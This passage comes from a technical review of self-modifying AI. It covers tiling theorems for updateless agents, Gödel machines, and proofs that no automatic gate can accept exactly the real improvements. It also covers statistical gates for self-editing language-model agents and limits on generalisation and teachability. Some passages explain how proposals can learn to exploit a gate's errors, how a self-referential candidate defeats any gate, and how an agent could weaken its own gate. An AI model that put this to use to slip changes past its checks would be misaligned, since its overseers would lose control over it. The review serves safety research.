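Every result of this kind also needs a fairness assumption, because an environment could penalise agents for keeping their decision rule. Demski and colleagues consider it fair to penalise an agent for walking east, an action it can avoid, but unfair to penalise it for being written in C++ instead of Python.

Policy Fairness makes this precise by assuming that two policies have the same expected utility whenever they match once their edits are removed. For example, the valve controller might plan to resolder its own circuits on Monday so that it is bound to close valve 3 on Tuesday. In the edit-free version of this policy, it moves the soldering iron in the same way on Monday but changes nothing, and it still closes valve 3 on Tuesday.

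This assumption excludes some of the bargaining cases of Miller and colleagues, such as those where Alice cooperates only with agents whose code contains a dislike of breaking promises, because she is then responding to how the agent thinks. If she instead cooperates with any agent that she predicts will keep its promise, an updateless agent can win her trust without editing itself, since it would have wanted to commit to keeping its word.

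Theorem 1 assumes only Policy Fairness and states that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification. This follows directly because every such policy has an edit-free version that is worth just as much. The agent may still edit itself when it expects to lose nothing by doing so.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying. UDT 1.1 makes all its choices in one enormous calculation, so no part of the agent has to trust another part whose choices it can't foresee. Real agents, however, have to do new calculations when they meet a new situation.

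**Theorem 2** gives the same assurance for individual actions under UDT 1.0, which leaves later choices open. It adds an assumption called Policy Coordination, which requires that if some policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent follows, each of that policy's actions, considered separately, must look at least as good as the agent's own. The red-pressing agent violates this assumption because two greens beat two reds, but green alone looks worse than red alone.

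With both assumptions, the proof is again short. The edit-free version of the agent's own policy is as good as the policy itself, so by Policy Coordination each action in the edit-free version looks at least as good as the action it replaces, even if that action is an edit. The result depends almost entirely on the new assumption. The agent trusts itself because the theorem assumes that it thinks well of its own decisions, which Demski and colleagues themselves call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption".

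**Theorem 3** is an attempt to derive the trust from the agent's reasoning about its own decision rule. Each edit may change only one other choice and may not force further edits. The proof shows that editing is worth no more than the best ordinary action by going through a series of values, each of which must be at least as high as the one before. The right-hand column applies the steps to a red-pressing agent considering whether to rewire its second choice to green.

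| What the agent evaluates | Why the value can't fall at this step | Button example |
|---|---|---|
| Making the edit | (starting point) | $10 |
| Pretending to make the edit now, with the later choice as the edit would have fixed it | Fine-Grained Fairness: only the resulting choices matter | $10 |
| The best ordinary action now, with the best specific choice later | Picking the best options can't lower the value | $10 |
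| The best ordinary action now, with whatever later choice comes out of calculating the best pair | Faith in Joint Argmax: the agent expects the calculation to achieve the best value | $10 |
| The best ordinary action now, with whatever its own rule picks later | Action Coordination: its rule and the joint calculation pick the same action | $4 |
| The best ordinary action now | Knowledge of Decision Procedure: it already knows that it will follow its rule | $4 |

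In the button example, the chain fails at Action Coordination because the best pair contains green, but the agent expects its own rule to pick red. Where the chain holds, the agent needs to know only that UDT 1.0 will determine its later action, not what that action will be.

Most of the trust now comes from an assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax, named after "argmax", the option with the highest score. Suppose that, given what the controller knows today, its best move tomorrow is to close valve 3, which it values at 8. If it also knows that its calculations sometimes go wrong, and so expects tomorrow's choice to be worth only 7, it would rather commit today to closing valve 3. The assumption excludes this kind of self-doubt. It therefore also excludes many of the error-prone agents that Tětek and colleagues studied, at least if those agents know how they err.

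Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They consider the assumption almost a violation of the Vingean principle. They are also unhappy with the severe limit on edits, which they think future work could relax, and with how much the agent has to calculate about its own expectations. Christiano and colleagues' system could make that self-reference consistent, but no computer could run it. Demski and colleagues present all three theorems as preliminary sketches.

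### Agents that have to learn

Demski and colleagues have conjectures but no tiling theorem for agents that learn as they go. They would like to replace the idealised probabilities in Theorem 3 with those of a logical inductor, but an updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. An agent that always did what it would have committed to at the start would be acting on guesses it made before doing any reasoning.

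They use a variant of counterfactual mugging to describe what the agent should do instead. The coin is biased, with every degree of bias equally likely, and the agent first sees some demonstration tosses. Suppose that after tails the being considers only what the agent would have done given the tosses it actually saw. Then the agent should pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. After eight demonstration tosses that all land heads, the chance of another head is 9/10, so the agent should pay. After ten heads, the chance is 11/12, so the agent should refuse. If the being instead averages over every sequence of tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should pay no matter which tosses it saw.

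UDT 1.1 gets both cases right because it learns from the tosses when learning helps it and ignores them otherwise. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking the same way, so that a bad starting point does little harm once it has worked out something better. Nobody has yet shown how to build such an agent.

Part of the problem is that thinking doesn't produce a list of observations. The closest equivalent is the agent's whole state of belief, but a sentence describing that state would be longer than any sentence to which the inductor has so far assigned a probability. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that also assigns probabilities to such sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this inductor, with a few further consistency conditions, would allow a version of UDT 1.0 that tiles.

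A limited result exists for a simpler agent that is built on a logical inductor and doesn't use updateless reasoning. Under strong assumptions, this agent eventually expects its own future choices to do at least as well as those of any rival procedure that it can quickly work out in advance. The result covers only a fixed number of steps. Over a longer period, the agent has to trust itself at every step, and the inductor's guarantee for each step only holds after some time. If the period keeps growing, the guarantees may never all hold at once.

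Learning also gives the agent little evidence about the edits that matter most. It learns the results of its usual actions but may stay wrong indefinitely about an option it never tries, such as rewriting its own code. If it does try a permanent rewrite, the consequences continue for as long as it runs, so it never sees them all. For this reason, Demski and colleagues expect even the most realistic tiling theorems to keep some limit on self-modification.

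In the three theorems, self-modifying actions form a separate class and always have exactly the effect the agent expects. Demski's follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), relaxes this idealisation by letting any action have some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. Demski calls this an incremental improvement in *Understanding Trust Project Update* (January 2026).

Another of his projects assumes limited computation from the start. According to *Abram Demski*, a page from MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, the project uses one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent the progress of AI, to study when one should trust the other. The self-trust theorem can't answer that question because it compares the earlier and later beliefs of a single inductor.

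## What theorems say about automatic checks on self-modification

Demski and colleagues ask when an agent would choose to leave its own decision rule alone. Another approach lets a system propose any change to itself and uses an automatic check, or gate, to accept or reject each one. The strictest gates accept only changes that come with a proof. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes the best-known design of this kind.

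### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other, the proof searcher, looks for a rewrite of the machine's software together with a proof that the rewrite is worth making. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, what the designers know about the environment, and the utility function, which accounts for computing time. A rewrite can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

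The machine makes a rewrite only after proving a statement of this form:

expected utility of switching to the new program at time t > expected utility of continuing with the old software at time t

The machine also checks that t has not already passed, because finding and checking the proof takes time. It only has to show which utility is higher, without calculating either.

Continuing with the old software means continuing the search, so the right-hand side already includes any better rewrite the search would find later. If waiting were better, the inequality would be false. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", in the sense that making it now beats waiting for an alternative.

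The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but a consistent theory can still prove false statements, as Weaver's example showed. The conclusion therefore also requires the axioms to be right about utility. The optimum also depends on the machine's proof searcher. If a poor searcher would take a century to find an excellent rewrite, the machine can correctly accept a mediocre one today.

Nobody has built a useful Gödel machine. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber wrote that no practical implementation existed yet and that building one would probably require choosing the axioms and the initial proof searcher carefully. The axioms have to describe a complicated environment accurately and still allow proofs short enough to find.

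The search is also extremely slow. Schmidhuber's searcher tries out programs that write proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of the running time. In a language with 10 instructions, a program 20 instructions long gets about 10^-20 of the running time. Even if that program needs only 1,000 steps to write its proof, the search takes about 10^23 steps, or three million years at a billion steps per second. The machine may replace its searcher with a faster one, but only after the original searcher finds the proof for that change.

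Schmidhuber also considered whether a later rewrite could undo the benefits of an earlier one. He answered that a proof of the inequality for one rewrite covers all the later rewrites it leads to, so all the meta-levels collapse into one. This is correct for any rewrite that has such a proof, but the Löbian obstacle limits which rewrites have one. If the new software keeps a proof searcher with the same axioms, the machine generally faces the parent valve controller's problem of trusting proofs it hasn't seen yet. Schmidhuber suggests that doubling the proof searcher's speed may be easy to justify, but even that change makes later rewrites happen sooner, which helps only if those rewrites are good.

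The obstacle does not arise when the new software will never rewrite itself. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine earns the maximum reward by pressing a lever repeatedly, and a short proof shows that it should stop its lengthy preparations and start pressing. The changes that are easiest to prove useful may therefore be those that end self-improvement.

### Why no gate can accept exactly the real improvements

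*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that any automatic gate that never accepts a bad change, such as one that demands proofs, must also reject some good ones.

In their simplest case, a program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0. Otherwise it scores 0. The gate, V, looks at the current program p and a candidate q, and always reaches a decision. Suppose V accepts q exactly when q scores higher than p. Let p be a program that outputs 0, and let q be a program that does the following:

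1. Run V on p and q.
2. If V accepts, output 0.
3. If V rejects, output 1.

The program q refers to its own code. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem shows that such programs exist, much as Gödel's method provides sentences that refer to themselves. V always reaches a decision, so q always produces an output. If V accepts q, q outputs 0 and is no improvement on p. If V rejects q, q outputs 1 and is a real improvement. V is wrong in both cases, so no gate of this kind exists. Moser and colleagues also wrote a version of the proof for the proof checker Lean.

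A gate can easily avoid accepting bad changes by rejecting everything, or avoid missing good ones by accepting everything. A Gödel machine with true axioms makes no bad changes, but it misses infinitely many good ones, because a program can list every proof in a formal system but no program can list every real improvement. To do so, it would have to recognise all the current programs that score 0 because they run forever, which is impossible.

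Much of this follows from a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem applies to "scores higher than p" for a fixed p, because some programs have that property and others don't. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result for gates is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, but their proof also constructs the candidate that defeats the gate.

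The construction also extends to a task that looks easier. A search procedure receives the code of a program that generates candidates, and must return an improvement if one exists. The generator's first candidate can output 0 if the procedure picks it and 1 otherwise, while every other candidate is a copy of p. The procedure then either picks the first candidate, which makes that candidate a bad one, or misses the only improvement.

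Making the gate random doesn't help. If a random gate were right at least two thirds of the time on every pair of programs, another program could work through all the gate's possible coin tosses, take the majority decision and always be right, which the theorem rules out. Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder for anyone to construct q, but q still exists. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not a fixed program.

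Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether a system already certified as safe will still be safe after its next self-modification. He concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute.

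Some self-modifying systems can still be certified, because the theorem rules out only a single algorithm that gives the right answer for all systems. Engineers can choose a system whose changes they are able to check. Milawa, for example, may reject some sound proof checkers, but users can rely on the ones it installs.

### What limited testing restores

Real tests have time limits. Moser and colleagues show that a gate can judge scores from such tests without error if it runs each candidate for at most T steps, considers a fixed number of candidates, and limits the time for generating each one. The gate runs every candidate and compares the results. The candidate that does the opposite of what the gate predicts no longer works, because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself. That takes more than T steps, so the candidate runs out of time and scores 0.

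This guarantee covers only what the test measures. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes in which the measured score rises every round while the true score falls. Suppose the true score counts how many of 10 tasks the system eventually solves, and the measured score counts only those it solves within the time limit.

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Never solved | Measured score | True score |
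|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each new version solves one task faster and stops attempting another that the previous version solved too late. The gate had already counted the late task as a failure, so it detects no loss. None of the versions contains any reference to the gate or any attempt to exploit it.

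A test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, and Moser and colleagues recommend running one occasionally. They leave open how far the true score could fall if whatever proposes the changes adapts to the schedule of longer tests. The example shows that a gate can make every decision correctly by its own measure and still let the system get worse, but it is artificial and doesn't show how often real systems drift this way.

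### Risk that adds up over many changes

A gate, meaning an automatic check that accepts or rejects each proposed change, can eventually let an unsafe change through even if its error rate is small. If it accepts 1% of unsafe changes and the system proposes 500 of them, the chance that none gets through is less than 1%. To keep the total risk limited over an endless series of changes, the error rate has to keep falling. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether it can fall fast enough without the gate also rejecting almost every safe change.

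Write δₙ for the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change at step n, and aₙ for the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens sets two conditions:

- The sum δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + ... is finite, which leaves some chance that no unsafe change ever gets through.
- The sum a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + ... is infinite, so the gate never stops accepting safe changes.

The main theorem concerns gates that classify changes by a set of measurements. It assumes that the measurements never fully separate safe changes from unsafe ones, so that any range of values that safe changes can fall in, unsafe changes can fall in too. It follows that

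aₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β

where β is between 0 and 1, and C depends on β and on how different the two groups are. For example, suppose δₙ falls as 1/n² and the bound holds with β = 3/4. Then aₙ is at most C/n^1.5, and all the aₙ together add up to less than 2.7 × C. The gate therefore accepts only a finite number of safe changes on average, and the second condition fails. The same happens whenever δₙ falls at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1, provided the two groups are similar enough.

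Scrivens also calculates the limit for a finite number of steps. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves whose averages are one standard deviation apart, and the error rates may add up to 1. Over a million steps, that allows an error rate of one in a million per step. The gate's threshold must then be 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe score, which is 3.75 above the average safe score, so only about 87 safe changes in a million pass. The last column of the table shows a gate that makes no errors and accepts half of all safe changes.

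| Steps | Safe changes the best classifier accepts | Safe changes the error-free gate accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 87 | 500,000 |

These figures assume that a safe change is available at every step. The main theorem also assumes that the two groups don't change over time and that the system's parameters vary continuously. It has an exception for error rates that fall very slowly, such as 1/(n × (ln n)²), which can satisfy both conditions in principle. The finite limits in the table also apply to those error rates.

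Scrivens proposes avoiding the limit by accepting only changes that stay close to a verified system. Suppose the verified valve controller keeps the water at least 10 cm below the rim in a set of scenarios, and changing its settings by one unit provably moves the water level by at most 2 cm. Every controller less than 5 units away from it is then safe in those scenarios. A gate that accepts only these controllers never accepts an unsafe one and can keep accepting safe ones forever.

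Scrivens describes this as the difference between classifying changes and verifying them. But the new gate also classifies changes, by their distance from the verified controller. The theorem doesn't apply to it because no unsafe controller lies within 5 units of the verified one, so safe and unsafe changes don't overlap in that range. The theorem is better understood as a limit on gates whose measurements never completely rule out danger.

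The second condition also counts accepted changes whether or not they improve anything. The controller's settings could keep changing within the 5-unit region forever without getting better. Someone has to verify a new starting point before the settings can move beyond that region.

Scrivens tried the method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and counted a change as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 sampled changes inside the accepted region were safe, but so were 92 of 100 outside it. The claim of zero errors depends on the maximum rate at which perplexity could change, which Scrivens estimated from random samples.

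### Statistical tests in place of proofs

For most changes to a learned system, the only evidence of benefit is a test score, which varies by chance. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces Schmidhuber's proof with a statistical test of whether the candidate beats the current version on a fixed score. Unlike the proof, the test doesn't compare the candidate with all future rewrites. The test, its data and the record of past attempts are kept in a protected layer that the system can't edit.

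The designers choose a total error allowance, such as a 5% chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement. One way to divide it is to give attempt k a share of 5% / (k × (k + 1)). The first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83%, the third 0.42% and the tenth 0.045%. However many attempts there are, the shares never add up to more than 5%. The probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate error probabilities, so it stays within the allowance. This holds even if earlier results influence later candidates, as long as each test remains valid given everything that happened before it. Testing each candidate on fresh data drawn after the candidate is fixed meets this requirement.

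One version of the test works like a series of bets. It starts with $1 and, on each new test item, bets part of its money that the candidate will do better than the current version. If the candidate is no better, the bets are fair at best, and the probability of ever reaching $40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The first candidate passes if the money reaches $40, but the tenth passes only if it reaches $2,200.

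Later attempts need more evidence, but the amount grows slowly. Wu and colleagues give a formula for a simpler test with a fixed number of items. By that formula, about 59,000 items are enough on the first attempt, and about 126,000 on the hundredth, for a 90% chance of accepting a real improvement of 2 percentage points. An improvement of 1 point takes four times as many. A gate can therefore keep reducing its error rate without rejecting everything, if it can keep collecting more data. The extra data makes good and bad changes easier to tell apart, whereas Scrivens assumes that the overlap between them stays the same.

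Wu and colleagues prove that the expected number of accepted changes is finite if the evidence available for each attempt is limited in a certain sense. But for tests with 512 binary observations, the upper bound on this number is 2^512 times the error allowance, which is far too large to be useful in practice.

Wu and colleagues' experiments give mixed support. In one, they ran 2,000 trials of 40 rounds each, in which a program chose how finely to divide the range when estimating 36 integrals. A gate that accepted any candidate that did better on eight sampled comparisons made at least one bad change in 76.5% of trials. The Statistical Gödel Machine made none and raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it used almost nine times as many comparisons. A simpler gate that allowed a 5% error rate on every test also made no bad changes, and it did slightly better with fewer comparisons.

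In simulations, dividing the allowance reduced the share of trials with any error from 3–4% to 0.2% or less. Almost all the errors it prevented were cases of accepting changes that made no difference, and the stricter gate led to lower final scores because it missed more improvements.

Wu and colleagues also tested the gate on an image classifier, but with only two proposed changes. It accepted the first, which raised accuracy on separate images from 65.4% to 77.4%, and rejected the second, whose apparent gain disappeared on fresh data. A 2026 revision of the paper treats the earlier, longer training runs as exploratory. In some of them, the confidence bounds did not support the changes that the original charts marked as accepted.

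*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) compared gates on language-model agents that edit their own harness (the prompts, memory and control code around the model). The tests covered three benchmarks and two models, with five runs of 30 rounds for each combination. A greedy gate accepted any change that scored higher on the validation examples, and on average 46% of the changes it accepted were not improvements. One version of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted no changes, and another accepted three across all the runs.

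This is partly because each benchmark had only 200 validation examples. With so few, the fixed-size test of Wu and colleagues would require a measured gain of more than 19 points to accept even a first candidate at the 2.5% level.

Gao and colleagues propose a gate called TRUST, which limits the expected share of accepted changes that are bad, instead of the chance of accepting any bad change. Each acceptance makes later tests less strict, because one mistake is then a smaller share of the total. Only 2.8% of the changes TRUST accepted were not improvements, but its formal guarantee is much weaker. With the settings Gao and colleagues used, it allows up to 30% of accepted changes to lower the true score by 10 points or more. Smaller losses don't count toward that limit, so they could add up. Wu and colleagues note that earlier work on updates to medical software called this gradual decline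 "bio-creep".

The final scores were closer than one would expect from the error rates. Averaged over the six combinations, the agents gained 24.8 points with TRUST and 23.6 with the greedy gate. The greedy gate's mistakes caused temporary setbacks, and the largest fall from an earlier peak averaged about 5 points.

TRUST also reuses the same 200 examples in every round, so it has to correct for the possibility that later candidates fit those examples by chance. It requires more evidence when an example may already have been used, but Gao and colleagues have no method for calculating how much more. In one setting, 23% of the changes accepted without the correction were not improvements, compared with 10% with the default correction and none with a stronger one.

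### Do worst cases matter for ordinary updates?

Ordinary software updates don't run the gate on themselves and then do the opposite of what it predicts. Moser and colleagues say their theorems don't rule out self-improvement or useful gates for restricted settings. Schmidhuber had made a similar point about Rice's theorem, which concerns infinite classes of functions, while a real machine handles a limited number of events in a limited lifetime.

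However, a gate can let bad changes through even when nobody designs them to exploit its errors. Suppose 1% of proposed changes are real improvements, and the gate misclassifies 5% of good changes and 5% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, it accepts about 10 good changes and 50 bad ones, so more than 80% of the accepted changes are bad. If the system then bases new proposals on the accepted ones, it will tend to produce more of the bad changes that the gate misses. Moser and colleagues point out that a proposer can learn to predict the gate's decisions just from seeing which changes it accepts and rejects.

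The experiments with greedy gates support part of this reply. The gates accepted many bad changes even though nobody had designed the proposals to fool them. But many of those mistakes were due to chance and could be corrected with more data, and they had little effect on the final scores in the tests by Gao and colleagues. Collecting more data doesn't help when a test measures the wrong thing. In the example with 10 tasks, even a perfect measurement of the limited score would approve every harmful change.

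Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine and warns that proposals may exploit any error the test allows. An accepted edit can also change the kind of data used to judge the system, so Sengupta's gate requires a larger gain when the data shifts. Wu and colleagues say the combined method has not been proved safe.

We can't tell from theorems alone how strong this pressure will be in a real system. That depends on how many candidates compete in each round, how much the proposer learns about the gate's decisions, and whether the test data is new each time. Fresh data is expensive, so systems often reuse the same tests. A learner with more capacity can often fit reused data more closely without really improving, and self-modification can increase that capacity.

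## Learning theory on changes that destroy the ability to generalise

A spam filter that memorised its training messages would make no mistakes on them but would be useless on new ones. Learning theory studies generalisation, which is how far good performance on past examples carries over to new ones. Its standard results assume that the learner chooses from a fixed set of predictors. Wang and colleagues ask which of those results still hold when the learner can enlarge the set.

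### When a good fit is evidence

A predictor's training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong. Its true error is the probability that it gets a new example wrong. The learner can measure only the training error, and how well that estimates the true error depends on how many different labellings of the examples the learner could have fitted.

Suppose the learner that classifies numbers by the sign of a polynomial receives 200 distinct numbers, each labelled A or B. A cubic polynomial crosses zero at most three times, so the label it assigns can switch at most three times along the number line. This limits cubics to about 2.6 million labellings of the 200 numbers, out of about 1.6 × 10^60 possible ones. If the labels came from coin tosses, the chance that any cubic would fit them all is less than 1 in 10^53, so a cubic that fits has almost certainly found a real pattern. A polynomial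 of degree 199, however, can fit any labelling of the 200 numbers, so a perfect fit gives no information about how well it will classify new ones.

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that a set of predictors can label in every possible way. For cubics it is four, because a cubic can switch labels at most three times along a line. Three switches are enough for any labelling of four points, but labelling five points A, B, A, B, A takes four. Polynomials of degree up to n have a VC dimension of n + 1, so for polynomials of all degrees together it is infinite.

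In the standard sense, a set of predictors is learnable if, for any target accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough to meet the target. The target might be a true error within 5 percentage points of the best in the set, with 99% confidence. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) explain in *Nonuniform Learnability*, a chapter of their textbook, that the number of examples needed may depend on the accuracy and confidence but not on the true labelling rule or the distribution of the data. For problems with two classes, the learnable sets are exactly those with a finite VC dimension.

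### The predictors an agent can reach

A self-modifying agent can move from one set of predictors to another. Wang and colleagues pool the predictors from every set that the agent's rule for accepting edits could lead it to adopt. They prove that this pool is learnable, for any distribution of data, if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

Of the five parts of a learner that may change, the representation and the architecture can enlarge the pool of hypotheses. Once the pool is too rich to guarantee generalisation, a new update rule can't restore the guarantee because it can't shrink the pool. The scheduler can shrink the pool by blocking edits.

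Changing the underlying machine usually doesn't affect a learner's ability to generalise, but a loss of memory can. Suppose a learner has to find the cut-off above which whole numbers belong to class A. Cut-off rules have a VC dimension of only 1, but if an edit leaves the learner with 1,000 possible memory states, it can represent at most 1,000 cut-offs, and the true one may be larger than all of them.

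Both directions of the main proof apply classical results to the pool. First, suppose its VC dimension is at most K. With probability at least 1 − δ over m training examples, the training error and true error of every predictor in the pool differ by at most about

√((K + log(1/δ)) / m)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The bound has to cover every predictor at once because the agent chooses its set after seeing the data. Whichever set it ends up with, the predictor with the lowest training error then has a true error close to the best in that set.

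Now suppose the VC dimension is infinite. For any sample size m, there are 2m points that the pool can label in every possible way. Let the examples be drawn from these points with equal probability, and let a coin toss fix each point's label. After m examples, the learner has seen at most half of the points. It can only guess the labels of the rest, so its expected true error is at least 25%, although some predictor in the pool makes no errors. Collecting more examples does not restore the guarantee, because the same argument applies with a larger set of points.

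The first version of the paper, posted in October 2025, limited the capacity of each set separately, which is not enough. For example, each version of an agent might contain a single polynomial, which an edit can replace with any other. Each set then has a VC dimension of 0, because one predictor can't label a point both ways, but the pool contains every polynomial. The revised paper, which Wang and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, limits the capacity of the pool instead.

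### An agent that keeps raising the degree

Suppose the polynomial learner starts with degree 1 and moves to a higher degree whenever that lets it classify more training examples correctly. Negative numbers belong to class A and positive numbers to class B, but 10% of the labels are wrong, both in training and afterwards. The best predictor is a straight line through zero, which errs on 10% of new examples. It also makes about 20 mistakes on 200 training examples, so the learner keeps raising the degree until none remain, which happens by degree 199 at the latest. A degree in the high thirties is usually enough, because neighbouring labels disagree about 18% of the time.

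Each of these edits improves the fit. More data doesn't stop the agent from raising the degree, because 2,000 examples contain about 200 wrong labels to fit. The degree has no fixed limit as the data grows, so the guarantee fails.

The damage depends on what the polynomial does between the training points. If it switches class midway between neighbours with different labels, it gives each new example the label of the nearest training example and gets about 18% of them wrong, which is worse than 10% but far better than guessing. A polynomial with more freedom than necessary could do much worse.

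On a fixed sample, this agent stops once its fit is perfect. To prove that some agents keep adding capacity forever, Wang and colleagues assume a utility function that rewards capacity. They use this strong assumption only for these results. They point out that an agent without such a reward can still lose the guarantee if nothing limits the edits it may accept.

Learning is still possible when the range of degrees is unlimited. *Understanding Machine Learning III*, a post on the textbook, uses the same polynomials to illustrate a weaker guarantee called nonuniform learnability, in which the number of examples needed may also depend on which predictor the learner has to match. A learner can achieve this with a penalty that requires a larger improvement in fit for each higher degree. It then needs few examples when a simple polynomial works well and more when only a complicated one does. The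 agent above has no such penalty, so it raises the degree even to fit a single wrong label.

### The Two-Gate rule

Wang and colleagues propose a gate with two conditions. The designers set aside validation examples, which the agent doesn't train on. Before anyone looks at these, they also fix a permitted set of predictors with a VC dimension of at most K. The agent may accept an edit only if:

- all the predictors it would then choose from belong to the permitted set
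- the error on the validation examples falls by at least 2ε + τ

At a chosen level of confidence, the gap between validation error and true error is at most ε for every permitted predictor. The margin τ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting.

Suppose ε is 3 percentage points and τ is 1 point, so the measured error has to fall by at least 7 points for an edit to be accepted. If it falls from 20% to 13%, the old true error was at least 17% and the new one is at most 16%. Each accepted edit therefore lowers the true error by at least 1 point. If the agent starts with a true error of 30% and the best permitted predictor has 10%, it can accept at most 20 edits.

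The designers can reuse the same validation examples for every edit, because ε covers all the permitted predictors at once. This guarantee no longer holds if they adjust K, ε or τ after seeing the validation results. The validation set must also be large. If the constant in the formula is 1 and the confidence is 95%, keeping ε at 3 percentage points takes about 14,400 examples when K is 10 and about 226,000 when K is 200.

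The rule also guarantees that the final predictor comes close to the best in the agent's final set. The first version of the paper wrongly extended this guarantee to the whole permitted set, but the agent may never adopt the set that contains the best predictor. For example, an agent that stays with straight lines satisfies the revised guarantee even if a permitted cubic would do much better.

The guarantee holds only if the agent can't weaken the gate. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gate immutable, enforcing it from outside the agent, or requiring every edit to the gate to preserve the capacity limit. They acknowledge that the last option needs a further check on those edits, and they don't claim to have solved the resulting regress.

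An earlier version of the paper described a simulation that compared the Two-Gate rule with an agent that accepted any increase in capacity unless its training loss rose. The simulation used 150 training examples and 60 validation examples, with 35% of the labels flipped. The polynomial degree could rise to 30, and the capacity limit was 31. Polynomials of degree 30 in one variable have a VC dimension of 31, so if the simulation counted capacity this way, no change could have exceeded the limit and only the validation test could have made a difference. The revised paper reports no experiments.

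### Independent data and large networks

The theorem and the Two-Gate rule assume that every example is drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. That assumption fits a spam filter tested on a random sample of last month's mail better than an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. If an edit changes the data the agent will see, a gain on the old validation examples may not carry over to the new data, even with a strict limit on capacity.

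Requiring learning to work for every distribution causes a different problem for neural networks. For a common type of network with W adjustable weights, Wang and colleagues use a capacity bound proportional to W log W. With a million weights and a proportionality constant of 1, the capacity bound is about 14 million. Given 50,000 training images, the formula above then allows the true error to exceed the training error by more than 1,600 percentage points. No error rate can exceed 100%, so the resulting error bound is uninformative.

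Networks of this size can still classify new images well, even though many have enough capacity to memorise randomly assigned labels. Their success depends on regularities in real data and on which of the many well-fitting predictors training tends to find. The theorem leaves out both by design. Wang and colleagues concede that deep networks often generalise better than worst-case bounds suggest. A gate that strictly enforced such a bound would reject many networks that work.

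The distinction between choosing from a fixed list of candidates and adding to that list is useful even where the bounds are not. Engineers often use validation data to choose a network's depth or step size, and the theory covers this when they fix the candidates beforehand. Wang and colleagues warn that a self-modifying system can add candidates after seeing the results. For example, a coding agent might add a planner, then a memory, then a new repair loop, all to pass the same visible tests. The theory gives a reason to distrust these gains, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how many are false.

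### Does the theorem apply to safety training?

Wang, Dorchen and Jin extended the argument to safety training in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (June 2026). They call a self-modifying system teachable if it can still learn from human corrections after any edits its controls permit. People can supply only a limited number of corrections. If the system's capacity grows too large for those corrections to steer, it might treat each one as a special case and leave its wider behaviour unchanged. They describe this feedback as "statistically exhausted".

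This could happen, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. Unlimited capacity means that no fixed number of corrections is enough for every possible problem, but corrections may still generalise in a particular system. By worst-case standards, large language models already have far more capacity than their safety training could constrain, even without self-modification. Yet that training changes their behaviour, though imperfectly, on prompts it didn't include. The ratio of capacity to corrections is therefore not enough to determine whether a system is teachable.

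Wang and colleagues also warn about edits that reduce capacity, for example by removing a system's ability to represent concepts such as consent or deception. The theorem does not account for this loss, because it measures success against the best predictor the agent can still reach. An agent that reduced itself to one unchangeable predictor would satisfy the theorem perfectly but would never learn from a correction again. Wang and colleagues therefore propose adding a minimum level of teachability to the Two-Gate rule.

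Their small experiment examines a third possibility, that further training makes a learner less responsive. They trained one classifier until its step sizes totalled 2.40 and another until they totalled 5.76, then gave both the same corrections.

| Measurement | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar data | 91.7% ± 0.4 | 91.5% ± 0.5 |
| Test loss minus training loss | 0.030 ± 0.034 | 0.058 ± 0.037 |
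| Gain from corrections, in percentage points | 0.50 ± 0.39 | 0.44 ± 0.33 |

The gap between test and training loss nearly doubled, but both differences in the lower rows are smaller than the reported spreads. The two learners also chose from the same set of predictors, so the experiment does not test what happens when capacity grows.

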